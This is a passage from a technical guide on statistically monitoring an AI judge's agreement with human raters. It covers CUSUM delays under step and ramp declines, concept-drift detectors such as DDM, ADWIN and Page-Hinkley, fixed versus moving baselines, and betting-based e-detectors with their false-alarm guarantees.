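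A threshold of four standard deviations is a common default. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (Kundu, Doo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to track a model's sensitivity in simulated batches of mammograms. This threshold does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. In *KAISEN* (2026), which monitored clinical risk models for unequal performance between groups of patients, it produced a false alarm every 10 monitoring windows on average. Raising it to eight standard deviations lengthened this to 52 windows, but the chart then detected the change in only 38 of 48 runs, down from 41. In the runs where it did detect the change, the average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 windows, or from about 1,800 to 3,400 patients scored by a degraded model. These averages understate the delay because they exclude the runs in which the chart missed the change.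 Prathapan has described AIM-CU, a tool that helps users choose settings by estimating the delay that results from the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept.

The trial closest to monitoring a judge tracked how often people accepted an AI system's findings. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial chest X-ray products on past images at two groups of British hospitals. At each site, four readers each reviewed 180 images over ten sessions and accepted or rejected the AI's output. The researchers then charted each reader's agreement with the AI against the site's baseline, which was 70% at the second site. They worried that readers would come to accept the AI's findings too readily, which is the reverse of a judge's decline.

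No reader's chart crossed its limits at either site. But at the second site, a regression that pooled all four readers found that agreement rose significantly, from about 70% to just over 80% across the ten sessions. The regression used 720 reviews, while each chart used 180. In the running example, a sudden ten-point change takes an average of 131 labels to detect, so 180 reviews left little margin, especially for a change that built up gradually. The charts also had no reset, so any early shortfall in a reader's agreement offset part of the later rise.

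## Slow declines and concept-drift detectors

The CUSUM delays calculated so far assume that the disagreement rate jumps to a new level and stays there. A judge can also get worse gradually, which produces very little evidence at first. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline may never raise an alarm for such a decline.

### Four shapes of decline

A step is a sudden, lasting change. It typically follows a single event, such as a supplier replacing the model behind the judge or an operator editing the judge's prompt.

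A ramp is a change that grows over time. For example, users may bring slightly harder questions each month, or raters may slowly become stricter, as the human scorers did in the school testing programme described earlier.

In a gradual mixture, old and new behaviour coexist while the share of the new grows. A supplier might send a tenth of requests to a new model version in the first week and half of them by the fourth. If people disagree with the old version on 15% of items and with the new one on 25%, the overall disagreement rate is 20% when each version handles half the requests. Because each label is only a 1 or a 0, the sequence is statistically identical to a ramp that passes through the same rates. But an operator who records which version scored each item can compare the two versions directly and see that the gradual change is a step for each item that moved to the new version.

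A decline can also consist of several small steps, such as five updates that each add two percentage points. By the delay law for CUSUM, even a chart designed to detect a single rise from 15% to 17% needs about 5,900 labels, or 294 days, to detect it. The next update will probably arrive before then, so the operator has to detect the whole series, which looks much like a ramp.

The shape of the drift also affects how the operator should respond to an alarm. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) describes drift by its severity, duration, recurrence and speed of transition. It suggests that an abrupt change may call for complete retraining, a recurring change for an earlier version of the model, and a brief change for only a temporary fallback.

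### The cube-root rule

Suppose the disagreement rate rises by s with every label. The rate at the i-th label after the onset is then s × i above the baseline. A small rise of d adds about d² / (2v) to the evidence per label, where v is the variance of one label, 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 in the running example. Adding up the contributions gives:

evidence after n labels ≈ s²(1² + 2² + … + n²) / (2v) ≈ s²n³ / (6v)

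As with a step, the delay is roughly the time this total takes to reach the logarithm of the average run length:

delay ≈ (6v × ln(average run length) / s²)^(1/3)

Suppose the running example's judge declines steadily from 15% to 25% over 60 days, or 1,200 labels, so s is 0.10 / 1,200. The next table compares the evidence from this ramp with that from a sudden decline to 25%. The target is ln(7,300), or about 8.9.

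| Days since the change began | Disagreement rate on the ramp | Evidence from the ramp | Evidence from a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7% | 0.07 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 18.3% | 0.6 | 13.5 |
| 30 | 20.0% | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| 40 | 21.7% | 4.6 | 27.0 |
| 50 | 23.3% | 9.1 | 33.8 |

The ramp reaches the target after about 993 labels, near day 50, when disagreement is already about 23%. By then the judge has issued roughly 4,100 more verdicts that a person would have reversed than it would have at its baseline rate.

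Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derive the same cube-root expression for normally distributed measurements whose mean begins to rise linearly. They also prove that no monitor can do appreciably better when false alarms are very rare. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, give a more general law, in which the delay is the time the expected evidence takes to reach the logarithm of the average run length. That evidence grows linearly with time after a step change and with the cube of time during a ramp.

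Collecting more labels shortens the detection delay much less for a ramp than for a step. Going from 20 labels a day to 160 cuts the delay for a step to an eighth, but only halves the delay for the ramp, from 50 days to 25. Doubling the labels to 40 a day shortens the ramp's delay by about ten days. Most of the delay is spent waiting for the decline to become large enough to detect, and extra labels don't make it grow faster.

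Slower ramps trigger the alarm at a lower disagreement rate but do more damage before then:

| Time to go from 15% to 25% | Alarm by the rule | Disagreement at the alarm | Extra verdicts a person would reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | day 50 | 23.3% | 4,100 |
| 120 days | day 79 | 21.6% | 5,200 |
| 365 days | day 166 | 19.5% | 7,500 |

These figures are approximations that hold the variance fixed and assume the operator knows when the ramp began and how steep it is. In practice, a monitor has to try many possible starting points. CUSUM can do this for a step with one running number, but Liang and colleagues show that this shortcut fails for a ramp, because each label's weight depends on when the ramp is assumed to have started. In one of their examples, the best-supported starting point after two observations is the second, and a large third observation moves it back to the first.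 They therefore store a window of recent observations and test every starting point within it. The window has to be longer than the expected delay, so the 60-day ramp needs a window of at least 1,000 labels.

### Control charts under a linear trend

Industrial statisticians have studied this problem for decades because machine tools wear out gradually. Bissell (1984) analyzed control charts and CUSUMs under a linear trend. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, compared several designs, including Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts.

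Published run lengths can be used to check the cube-root rule. The charts in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) run for an average of about 1,730 observations before a false alarm when there is no trend. Knoth's software documentation pages *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* reproduce the results. In the table below, the first column gives the rise per observation in standard deviations, and the second gives the value from the rule. The first CUSUM is designed to detect a step of 0.5 standard deviations, and the second a step of 1.5.

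| Rise per observation | Cube-root rule | CUSUM for small steps | CUSUM for large steps | EWMA with long memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 564 | 345 | 470 | 317 |
| 0.005 | 121 | 87 | 112 | 84 |
| 0.05 | 26 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The rule roughly predicts how the delay changes with the slope of the ramp. Between the first two rows, the ramp becomes ten times steeper, and the rule predicts a delay 4.6 times shorter, while the delay of the small-step CUSUM is four times shorter. But the rule overstates the delay for slow ramps, by about 60% in the first row, because a calibrated threshold lies well below the logarithm of the average run length, as it does for a step.

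The running example's 60-day ramp rises by about 0.00023 standard deviations per label. Scaling the small-step CUSUM results to this example suggests that its calibrated chart, designed for a step to 25%, would detect the ramp after roughly 650 labels, or about 33 days, when disagreement is a little over 20%. An operator should therefore treat day 50 as a cautious estimate and simulate the chart to get a better one.

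Monitors that combine many observations detect slow ramps sooner. Gan's 1991 results for EWMA charts, which Knoth reproduces, use an average run length of 500. For a rise of 0.001 standard deviations per observation, a chart that gives each new observation a weight of 0.676 takes 289 observations to raise an alarm, while one that gives it a weight of 0.047 takes 185. For a rise of a full standard deviation per observation, the chart with the larger weight is faster, taking 4.1 observations compared with 5.3.

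Some charts are designed to detect a ramp by estimating when it starts and how steep it is. Zou and colleagues found that a chart of this kind had the best overall performance on linear trends when false alarms were very rare. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, also reports faster detection than with the equivalent chart for step changes, if the drift is linear. Cao and colleagues found that their ramp chart was not significantly faster than charts designed for step changes, but it estimated the onset much more accurately. An operator needs an accurate onset to decide how far back to recheck the judge's verdicts. At 2,000 items a day, a two-week error means 28,000 verdicts are rechecked needlessly or missed.

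Cao and colleagues warn against turning the ramp into a step by monitoring week-to-week changes, because taking differences doubles the variance. In the running example, the 60-day ramp adds about 1.2 percentage points a week to the disagreement rate, while the difference between two weekly rates has a standard error of 4.3 points.

### Detectors from machine learning

In machine learning, "concept drift" is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs. Concept-drift detectors usually monitor a classifier's errors as the true labels arrive. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, stress that such a detector observes only the errors, not the drift itself. An operator can apply the same detectors to a judge by monitoring disagreements instead of errors.

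**DDM**, the Drift Detection Method (2004), calculates the disagreement rate since the start, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p) / n), after each label. It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when p + s reaches the stored p plus two stored standard errors, and an alarm when it reaches the stored p plus three. After an alarm, it restarts the calculation.

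DDM detects drift more slowly as its record grows, because p is an average over the whole record. Suppose the stored minimum equals the 15% baseline. If the judge's error rate rises to 25% after 1,000 labels, the expected value of p + s reaches the alarm level about 305 labels later, or in 15 days. If the rise comes after a year, the delay is about 674 labels, or 34 days. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) also notes that DDM can struggle with very slow drift.

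**EDDM**, the Early Drift Detection Method, was designed to detect gradual changes better. It measures the distance between successive disagreements, which shrinks when they become more frequent. With m for the average distance and σ for its standard deviation, it compares the current value of m + 2σ with the highest value so far:

(m + 2σ) / (highest m + 2σ)

With the usual settings, EDDM gives a warning when the ratio falls below 0.95 and an alarm when it falls below 0.90. At the 15% baseline, disagreements average 6.7 labels apart, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The detector is very sensitive, because the ratio falls to 0.90 when the disagreement rate reaches only about 16.6%. It is also unreliable with few labels, since the average distance still has a standard error of 17% after 30 disagreements, or about 200 labels. If early disagreements happen to be widely spaced, they can set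 a high maximum, and the return to normal spacing then looks like a decline. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) recommends EDDM over DDM for moderately gradual changes but warns that noise makes EDDM prone to false positives.

**Page-Hinkley** is a close relative of CUSUM. It adds up how far each label lies above the running average of all labels so far, after subtracting a small allowance δ:

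mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − average up to t − δ)

The alarm comes when mₜ is more than λ above its lowest value so far. Replacing the running average with a fixed 15% and setting δ = 0.047 and λ = 8.1 would give exactly the calibrated CUSUM of the running example. Common software defaults are instead δ = 0.005 and λ = 50. With these, a ten-point decline would add only 0.095 per label to mₜ on average, even against a fixed baseline, so the alarm would take more than 500 labels.

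*Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) describes Page-Hinkley as suited to sustained, gradual deviations. Any cumulative sum is suited to them, but Page-Hinkley's running average weakens this advantage because the average also rises during a decline.

**ADWIN**, short for adaptive windowing, comes from Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It stores a window of recent labels that grows while nothing changes. After each label, it considers ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ labels and a newer part with n₁. If the two disagreement rates differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part. With the strict correction for testing many splits, which divides the chosen error probability δ by the window length n, the threshold is:

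ε = √[½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n / δ)]

For 1,000 labels split in half, the threshold is 15.0 percentage points with δ = 0.05 and 17.0 points with δ = 0.002, a common default. A ten-point decline is likely to go undetected, even though each half holds 25 days of labels. Software often applies a looser correction, which uses the observed variance and divides δ by the logarithm of n instead of by n. This lowers the thresholds to 10.0 and 13.0 points, respectively, so a ten-point decline reaches the threshold about half the time at best.

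Of the four detectors, only ADWIN has a built-in bound on false alarms, so the operator has to simulate the false-alarm rates of DDM, EDDM and Page-Hinkley. If the disagreement rate is constant, the probability that ADWIN cuts its window at any given step is at most δ. Because this bound applies to each label, δ = 0.002 allows an average of up to 14.6 false alarms over a year of 7,300 labels, although the real number is usually much lower. To guarantee an average of at most one false alarm a year from this bound alone, the operator would have to set δ to 1/7,300, which raises the threshold for the split window to 18.5 points.

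The next table shows results for three of these detectors and CUSUM on a judge that has been stable for one year. For DDM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN, the delay is the time until the expected values cross the threshold.

| Monitor | Settings | Sudden decline to 25% | 60-day ramp to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | one false alarm a year | 6.6 days | about 33 days |
| Page-Hinkley | δ = 0.005, λ = 50 | 27 days | 59 days |
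| DDM | three standard errors | 34 days | 67 days |
| ADWIN | strict correction, δ = 0.05 | 37 days | 84 days |

Part of the gap comes from the settings. If the running average stayed at 15%, Page-Hinkley with these defaults would give a false alarm only about every 16 years, so there is room to lower λ and speed up detection. CUSUM also has the advantage of being set up with the baseline and the size of the decline. But the defaults are poorly suited to 20 labels a day, because programmers chose them for data streams with thousands of observations, where a delay of 700 observations may last only minutes.

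### Benchmarks on gradual drift

The benchmark by Iovine and colleagues compares ten detectors on 16 datasets, all at their default settings. The detectors generally scored worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. ADWIN found the largest share of changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM and Page-Hinkley gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

One preliminary test used an artificial stream with gradual changes. The detectors monitored the errors of several classifiers, including naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic model) and a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that learns as data arrive). Detection delays and the times between false alarms are measured in number of observations.

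| Classifier | Detector | Changes missed | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 40% | 518 | 9,728 |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 60% | 2,858 | 91,195 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 70% | 2,689 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 20% | 603 | 6,846 |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 40% | 975 | 70,801 |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 40% | 711 | 1,408 |

At 20 labels a day, the delays in the table range from 26 to 143 days. With the same settings, DDM raised false alarms about 170 times as often with the Hoeffding tree as with naive Bayes. An operator therefore can't copy a false-alarm rate from a benchmark and has to calibrate the detector on data that resemble the judge's own. CUSUM's poor results don't contradict its optimality, because in the benchmark it wasn't tuned to the baseline or the expected decline.

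*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) finds a similar trade-off between missed changes and false alarms. Across four kinds of artificial change, ADWIN detected 40% to 55% of the abrupt changes but only 10% to 34% of the gradual ones. DDM detected 69% to 89% of the gradual changes, but only 4% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

*What Changed?* tried to compare the detectors fairly by adjusting each one until it gave no false alarms on unchanged streams. DDM and EDDM gave false alarms at every setting tried. Page-Hinkley avoided false alarms only when its threshold was so high that it missed every change in SEA, a standard artificial stream. ADWIN missed 60% of those changes. Zero observed false alarms is a stricter requirement than one a year, so these results probably understate how well Page-Hinkley could detect drift in a judge.

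ADWIN's record on gradual drift is particularly mixed. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection* describes it as widely considered the gold standard for monitoring errors, able to handle both abrupt and gradual change. But in one phase of the experiments in *When to Retrain* (2026), ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of the 27 configurations with gradual drift. Many of the models in that study kept learning from new data, which held their errors down and left little to detect. A judge doesn't learn this way, so the study's tests of fixed models are more relevant. In those tests, errors rose visibly, but ADWIN's alarms used only 30% of the retraining budget under gradual drift. *When to Retrain* attributes this to the lack of a sharp contrast between the older and newer parts of ADWIN's window.

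### Fixed and moving baselines

When a judge declines slowly, deciding what to compare recent labels with is harder than choosing a detector. A fixed baseline is the rate measured at acceptance, while a moving baseline is calculated from later labels, such as those of the previous month.

Suppose the judge's rate of disagreement with people rises from 15% to 25% over a year, and the operator compares each 30-day period with the one before. The expected difference is only 0.8 percentage points, while its standard error is at least 2.1 points, so every monthly comparison looks normal. The disagreement rate in the last 30 days alone would be about six standard errors above a fixed baseline of 15%.

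The shorter a moving baseline's memory, the more of a steady decline it absorbs. A short window absorbs nearly all of it. An average over the whole record, as in Page-Hinkley, absorbs up to about half, because the average drop over a steady decline is half the current drop. ADWIN keeps old labels until it detects a change, so at first its window works much like a fixed baseline. Once it cuts the window, the remaining labels already include part of the decline, and ADWIN measures any further decline from that worse level.

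This behaviour makes sense in the setting researchers developed these detectors for. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes an "implicit contract" in drift-detection research that an alarm leads to retraining. A retrained model has a new normal error rate, so the old baseline no longer applies. An alarm about a judge, however, may lead only to an investigation. If the detector resets itself and nobody repairs the judge, the judge's worse performance becomes the new baseline.

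A moving baseline is the better choice when only sudden changes matter. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, built a monitor for fraud-detection models that compares the latest half-day of model scores with the previous three days. They wanted to catch changes within hours or days, such as a fraud attack or a popular sale, and comparing neighbouring periods works for this because it ignores slower changes in the business. The same method would also suit detecting an overnight replacement of a judge's model, given enough data from before and after.

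A baseline can also move because the human ratings behind it change. At Netflix, the acceptable range for the judge depends on how much the human raters vary in that week's sample. Kong and colleagues explain that a harder sample increases disagreement among the raters and widens the range, so the judge is not penalised for items that people also find difficult. But if the raters became less consistent over the months, the range would also widen, and the judge could slowly get worse without falling outside it.

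A fixed baseline avoids these problems but reacts to every lasting change, including harmless ones such as new guidelines for the raters. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore propose that an alarm prompt a review of the judge, the system it grades, the rubric and the mix of cases. They also caution that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard, so the operator should check the fallback in advance.

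For most judges, it is safest to keep the acceptance baseline until someone decides to replace it, and to measure the new one with fresh labels after the cause of the change is understood. An automatic reset leaves no record of that decision. The operator can run a moving comparison alongside the fixed one to catch sudden changes in a judge whose normal level has shifted for a known reason. Allowing each monitor one false alarm every two years keeps the total at one a year, but the fixed-baseline CUSUM then takes 7.6 days instead of 6.6 to detect a sudden decline to 25%.

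## Monitors that stay valid at every look

The calculation used to calibrate a CUSUM threshold assumes that labels are independent and that an unchanged judge disagrees with people on exactly 15% of items. Anytime-valid methods, which are based on a betting game, require weaker assumptions. Their limit on false alarms holds however often the operator checks the monitor and whatever makes the operator stop.

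### Testing by betting

Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge disagrees with people more often than its baseline. Each label multiplies the gambler's wealth by:

1 + λ(x − 0.15)

Here x is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the label. With λ = 1, a disagreement multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and an agreement by 0.85. If the true disagreement rate is 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. No betting strategy can reliably make money against a judge that stays at its baseline, so a large fortune is evidence that the judge has declined. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces this principle back at least to Ville's work of 1939.

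By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This is because the game is then fair at best, so a gambler who starts with 1 unit and stops on reaching 1/α has an expected wealth of at most 1. Since wealth is never negative, the probability of reaching 1/α, multiplied by 1/α, is also at most 1. An operator who raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm, even when checking after every label for years.

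The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative. If nothing has changed, its expected value is at most one at any stopping time, which is any rule for stopping that uses only the data seen so far. *Who Drifted* uses betting instead of a rolling z-test, which gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams when the paper tested it on a real judge.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions for such a bet. The value of λ must lie between 0 and the reciprocal of the baseline, about 6.67 here, because with a larger bet a single agreement would make the wealth negative. The labels need not be independent, and the disagreement rate may vary, as long as its expected value given the past never exceeds 15%. The outcome x can be any number from 0 to 1, so an operator with numeric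 scores could use the gap between judge and human, divided by the largest possible gap, without knowing how such gaps are distributed.

### The best bet is a likelihood ratio

Wealth grows by multiplication, so the best bet maximises the average logarithm of the multiplier. For a decline to 25%, that average is:

0.25 × ln(1 + 0.85λ) + 0.75 × ln(1 − 0.15λ)

The expected log growth of the wealth is largest at λ = (0.25 − 0.15) / (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.784. A disagreement then multiplies the wealth by 1.667, and an agreement multiplies it by 0.882. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms CUSUM adds. Ramdas and colleagues give the general result that the best bet for one known distribution against another is their likelihood ratio.

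Each label after the decline therefore adds an average of 0.0338 to the log-wealth, which is the information per label. If the judge is already at 25% when the betting starts, the wealth reaches 20 after an average of about 95 labels, or just under five days.

Betting too much is worse than betting too little. Half the best bet still gives 78% of the best growth rate, but with λ = 2 the average log-wealth falls by 0.019 per label, so the gambler eventually goes broke even though the judge has declined.

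### What a quiet period does to the wealth

A single e-process with a fixed bet is slow to detect a decline that comes late. At the 15% baseline, the log-wealth falls by an average of 0.030 per label, although rare lucky runs keep the expected wealth at 1. After 500 quiet labels, or 25 days, the log-wealth has fallen by about 15, leaving less than a millionth of the initial stake. If the judge then worsens to 25%, regaining the loss takes about 440 labels and reaching a wealth of 20 takes another 95 or so, for a total delay of nearly 27 days. After a quiet year, the delay is about 6,500 labels. A CUSUM without its reset would be slow for the same reason.

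Timans and colleagues find the same pattern in their bound on the delay, which grows in proportion to the time before the change. They reduce the damage by adapting the bet to the labels seen so far. With m for the average of past labels and s² for their variance, the bet is:

λ = (m − 0.15) / (s² + (m − 0.15)²)

They set the bet to zero if m is below the baseline and cap it at half the permitted maximum. A gambler who follows this rule mostly keeps the money while the judge is good. If m reaches 25%, the bet is 0.51, which gives about 90% of the best growth rate. But m is slow to reach 25% because it includes the labels from before the drift. After 500 labels at 15% and 100 at 25%, m is only 16.7% and the bet is only 0.12. Calculating m from a window of recent labels raises the bet sooner after drift begins.

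In experiments, this monitor kept false alarms within the set limit on tasks that included classifying satellite images whose content changed over the years. Comparing the running average error with an error threshold raised alarms sooner but produced too many false ones.

### Starting afresh at every label

The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues avoid the accumulated loss by adding a new gambler before each label, with a fresh unit of money. If the judge declines after a quiet year, the gambler who starts at that moment has lost nothing. One version, e-SR, adds up the wealth of all the gamblers, while e-CUSUM uses only the richest one. Neither has to store the individual fortunes:

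e-SR: Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

e-CUSUM: Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

Both e-SR and e-CUSUM start from M₀ = 0, and Lₙ is the multiplier for label n. With λ = 0.784, e-SR is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, and the logarithm of e-CUSUM is the ordinary CUSUM sum before its reset to zero.

If the alarm comes when M reaches b, the average run length is at least b. The reasoning is the same as for the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, but it requires only that the gamblers cannot expect a profit, not that the distribution is known. If the alarm comes at label T, the gamblers have put in T units, so b ≤ E[M at T] ≤ E[T]. The bound also holds for e-CUSUM, and the operator can set b to 7,300 without a simulation, even for numeric gaps whose distribution is unknown.

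Shin and colleagues used the method to look for an improvement, instead of a decline, in the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's results. They assumed only that no game's winning margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin had been −1 or worse. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the monitor raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

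At the same threshold, e-SR always raises the alarm at least as early as e-CUSUM. With b = 7,300, e-SR needs about 150 labels on average to detect a sudden decline to 25%, compared with 241 for e-CUSUM. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend e-SR when the operator cannot calibrate a lower threshold for e-CUSUM.

If the size of the decline is unknown, the operator can run several e-detectors with different bets and average them. The average is itself an e-detector, so the threshold stays the same. With three e-detectors designed for declines to 18%, 20% and 25%, the average reaches 7,300 by the time any one of them reaches 21,900. For a decline to 25%, averaging therefore adds at most about 32 labels (ln 3 / 0.0338) to the delay. Using the largest of the three instead of the average would not generally preserve the guarantee.

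### Early false alarms and a clock that counts labels

A monitor can have a long average run length and still be likely to raise an early false alarm. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that flips a coin to decide whether to raise an alarm at the first observation or the seventh. Its average run length is four, but half the time it gives a false alarm immediately. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds limits on false alarms by fixed times.

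Ramdas proves that e-detectors already satisfy such a limit. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm by time t is at most t/b. With b = 7,300, the chance is at most 1.9% in the first week (140 labels) and 8.2% in the first 30 days. The limit also holds when the end of the monitoring period depends on the data, such as when an operator monitors until the disagreements seen so far justify replacing the judge. In that case, the expected length of the period replaces t.

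An operator may want to accept more false alarms at the start, for instance just after installing a new judge. Ramdas compares two charts for bell-shaped data with an average run length of 100. One spreads its false alarms evenly, and the other has a 10% chance of a false alarm at the first observation. If a shift of one standard deviation is present from the start, the second chart detects it at once 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the first, but its worst-case delay is 11.5 observations instead of 10.8. No e-detector with a threshold of 100 could produce the second chart, because the t/b bound allows only a 1% chance of a false alarm at the first observation.

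Ramdas also describes a version in which the time t advances only when someone collects a sample, so the chance of a false alarm is at most the expected number of samples divided by b. This suits human labelling, which is often irregular. A team might label 20 items each weekday and none at weekends, then 100 a day after the supplier announces an update. With b = 7,300, the chance of a false alarm during the first 600 labels is at most 8.2%, whether they take a month or six days.

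To use this clock, the operator updates M only when a label arrives and adds no new gambler while labelling is paused. The operator may use earlier results to decide whether to collect a label, but not the outcome of that label. Discarding a label because of its outcome would break the guarantee.

Because b is counted in labels, faster labelling also brings false alarms sooner in calendar time. At 40 labels a day, b = 7,300 guarantees an average of only half a year between false alarms. Raising b to 14,600 restores the full year but delays detection by about half a day at the new pace.

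### Confidence sequences and the average since launch

An operator may want an estimate of the disagreement rate as well as an alarm. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, with a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

Betting can produce a confidence sequence. For each candidate rate, such as 14%, 15% or 16%, the operator runs bets that the true rate is higher and bets that it is lower. The interval contains every candidate that the bets have not yet won enough to reject. It is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. After 1,000 labels with a rate of 15%, an ordinary 95% interval extends 2.2 percentage points either side of the estimate, while a confidence sequence tuned for about that many labels extends roughly 3.4 points.

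Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to monitor a model whose correct labels arrive after its predictions. Applied to a judge, their method has three steps:

1. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the baseline disagreement rate from the acceptance labels.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower bound on the average disagreement rate since launch, using a confidence sequence.
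3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. Unlike a standard CUSUM, the method accounts for uncertainty in the baseline. The tolerance also lets the operator ignore changes too small to matter.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether the method could tell harmful changes from harmless ones. They showed several kinds of distorted images to a network trained on clean handwritten digits and set the alarm for a ten-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently triggered it, although shifted digits are among the easiest for a person to read. A monitor that reacted to any visible change would also have raised alarms for the harmless distortions.

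The weakness of the method, for a judge that declines late, is that it tracks the average since launch. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 15% of items for a quiet year of 7,300 labels, then on 25%, and the tolerance is five points. After n more labels, the true average since launch is:

15% + 10% × n / (7,300 + n)

The average reaches 20% only when n is 7,300, after another full year. By then the judge has issued about 73,000 more verdicts that a person would have reversed than expected at the baseline. This calculation ignores all uncertainty. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 acceptance labels gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated baseline. With the same margin here, the average would have to pass 22.5%, which would take 21,900 labels, or three years. The lower bound would take even longer to pass that level.

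An e-detector can use the same five-point tolerance without this dilution. The gamblers bet against a rate of 20% instead of 15%. With the best bet for a rate of 25%, each disagreement multiplies their wealth by 1.25 and each agreement by 0.9375. With b = 7,300, e-SR then detects the decline after about 480 labels, or 24 days, however long the quiet period lasted. The tolerance also protects against a baseline estimate that is too low. If the operator estimates 15% but an unchanged judge's true rate is 17.5%, the guarantee still holds for a bet against 20%, though not for one against 15%.

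Podkopaev and Ramdas also propose their own remedy of starting a separate test at each moment and raising an alarm when any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ, a result they take from Lorden.

The average since launch is still the right measure for some purposes, such as a contract that might require the judge's disagreement rate over the whole period to stay below 20%. With suitable confidence bounds, the method also allows the rate to change from day to day. Harder items on Mondays could push disagreement to 18% without causing a false alarm if easier items later in the week balanced them. A bet against 15%, however, loses its guarantee as soon as the expected rate exceeds 15%.

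### Choosing a guarantee and paying for it

If an alarm only prompts a review and monitoring will continue for years, the average run length is the more useful target, because the operator can plan for occasional false alarms. Controlling the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes more sense for a short trial, or when an alarm leads to something hard to undo, such as withdrawing a judge that blocks unsafe medical advice.

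Under the stricter guarantee, detection takes longer the later the drift begins. Shin and colleagues show that e-detectors can provide this guarantee if the gamblers' initial stakes add up to no more than 1 unit. For example, the gambler who starts at label j could receive 1 / (j(j + 1)) units. A gambler who starts after a year without drift then has a tiny stake and needs much more evidence to reach 20. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, to roughly 500 labels after one year without drift and 640 after ten.

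A compromise is to limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period. By the t/b rule, a limit of 5% over the first year requires b = 7,300 / 0.05 = 146,000.

The next table compares these choices for a sudden decline to 25% after a quiet year. The delays for the e-SR versions are approximate, and all except the last assume that the running statistic is at its lowest when the decline begins.

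| Guarantee | Monitor | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Average run length of 7,300, if the rate is exactly 15% | Calibrated CUSUM | 131 labels (6.6 days) |
| Average run length of at least 7,300, for any rate up to 15% | e-SR, b = 7,300 | 150 labels (7.5 days) |
| Same as above | e-CUSUM, b = 7,300 | 241 labels (12 days) |
| At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first year | e-SR, b = 146,000 | 240 labels (12 days) |
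| At most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm | e-SR with shrinking stakes | 500 labels (25 days) |
| Same as above | One fixed bet from the start | 6,500 labels (325 days) |

Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, explain why the weaker assumptions add so little delay in the second row. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay still follows the delay law, with the information per label calculated against the unchanged distribution that is hardest to tell from the new one. They also construct a monitor that achieves this delay for any data between fixed limits. With yes-or-no labels and unchanged rates up to 15%, the hardest case is a rate of 15%, so the law gives the same delay as for CUSUM.

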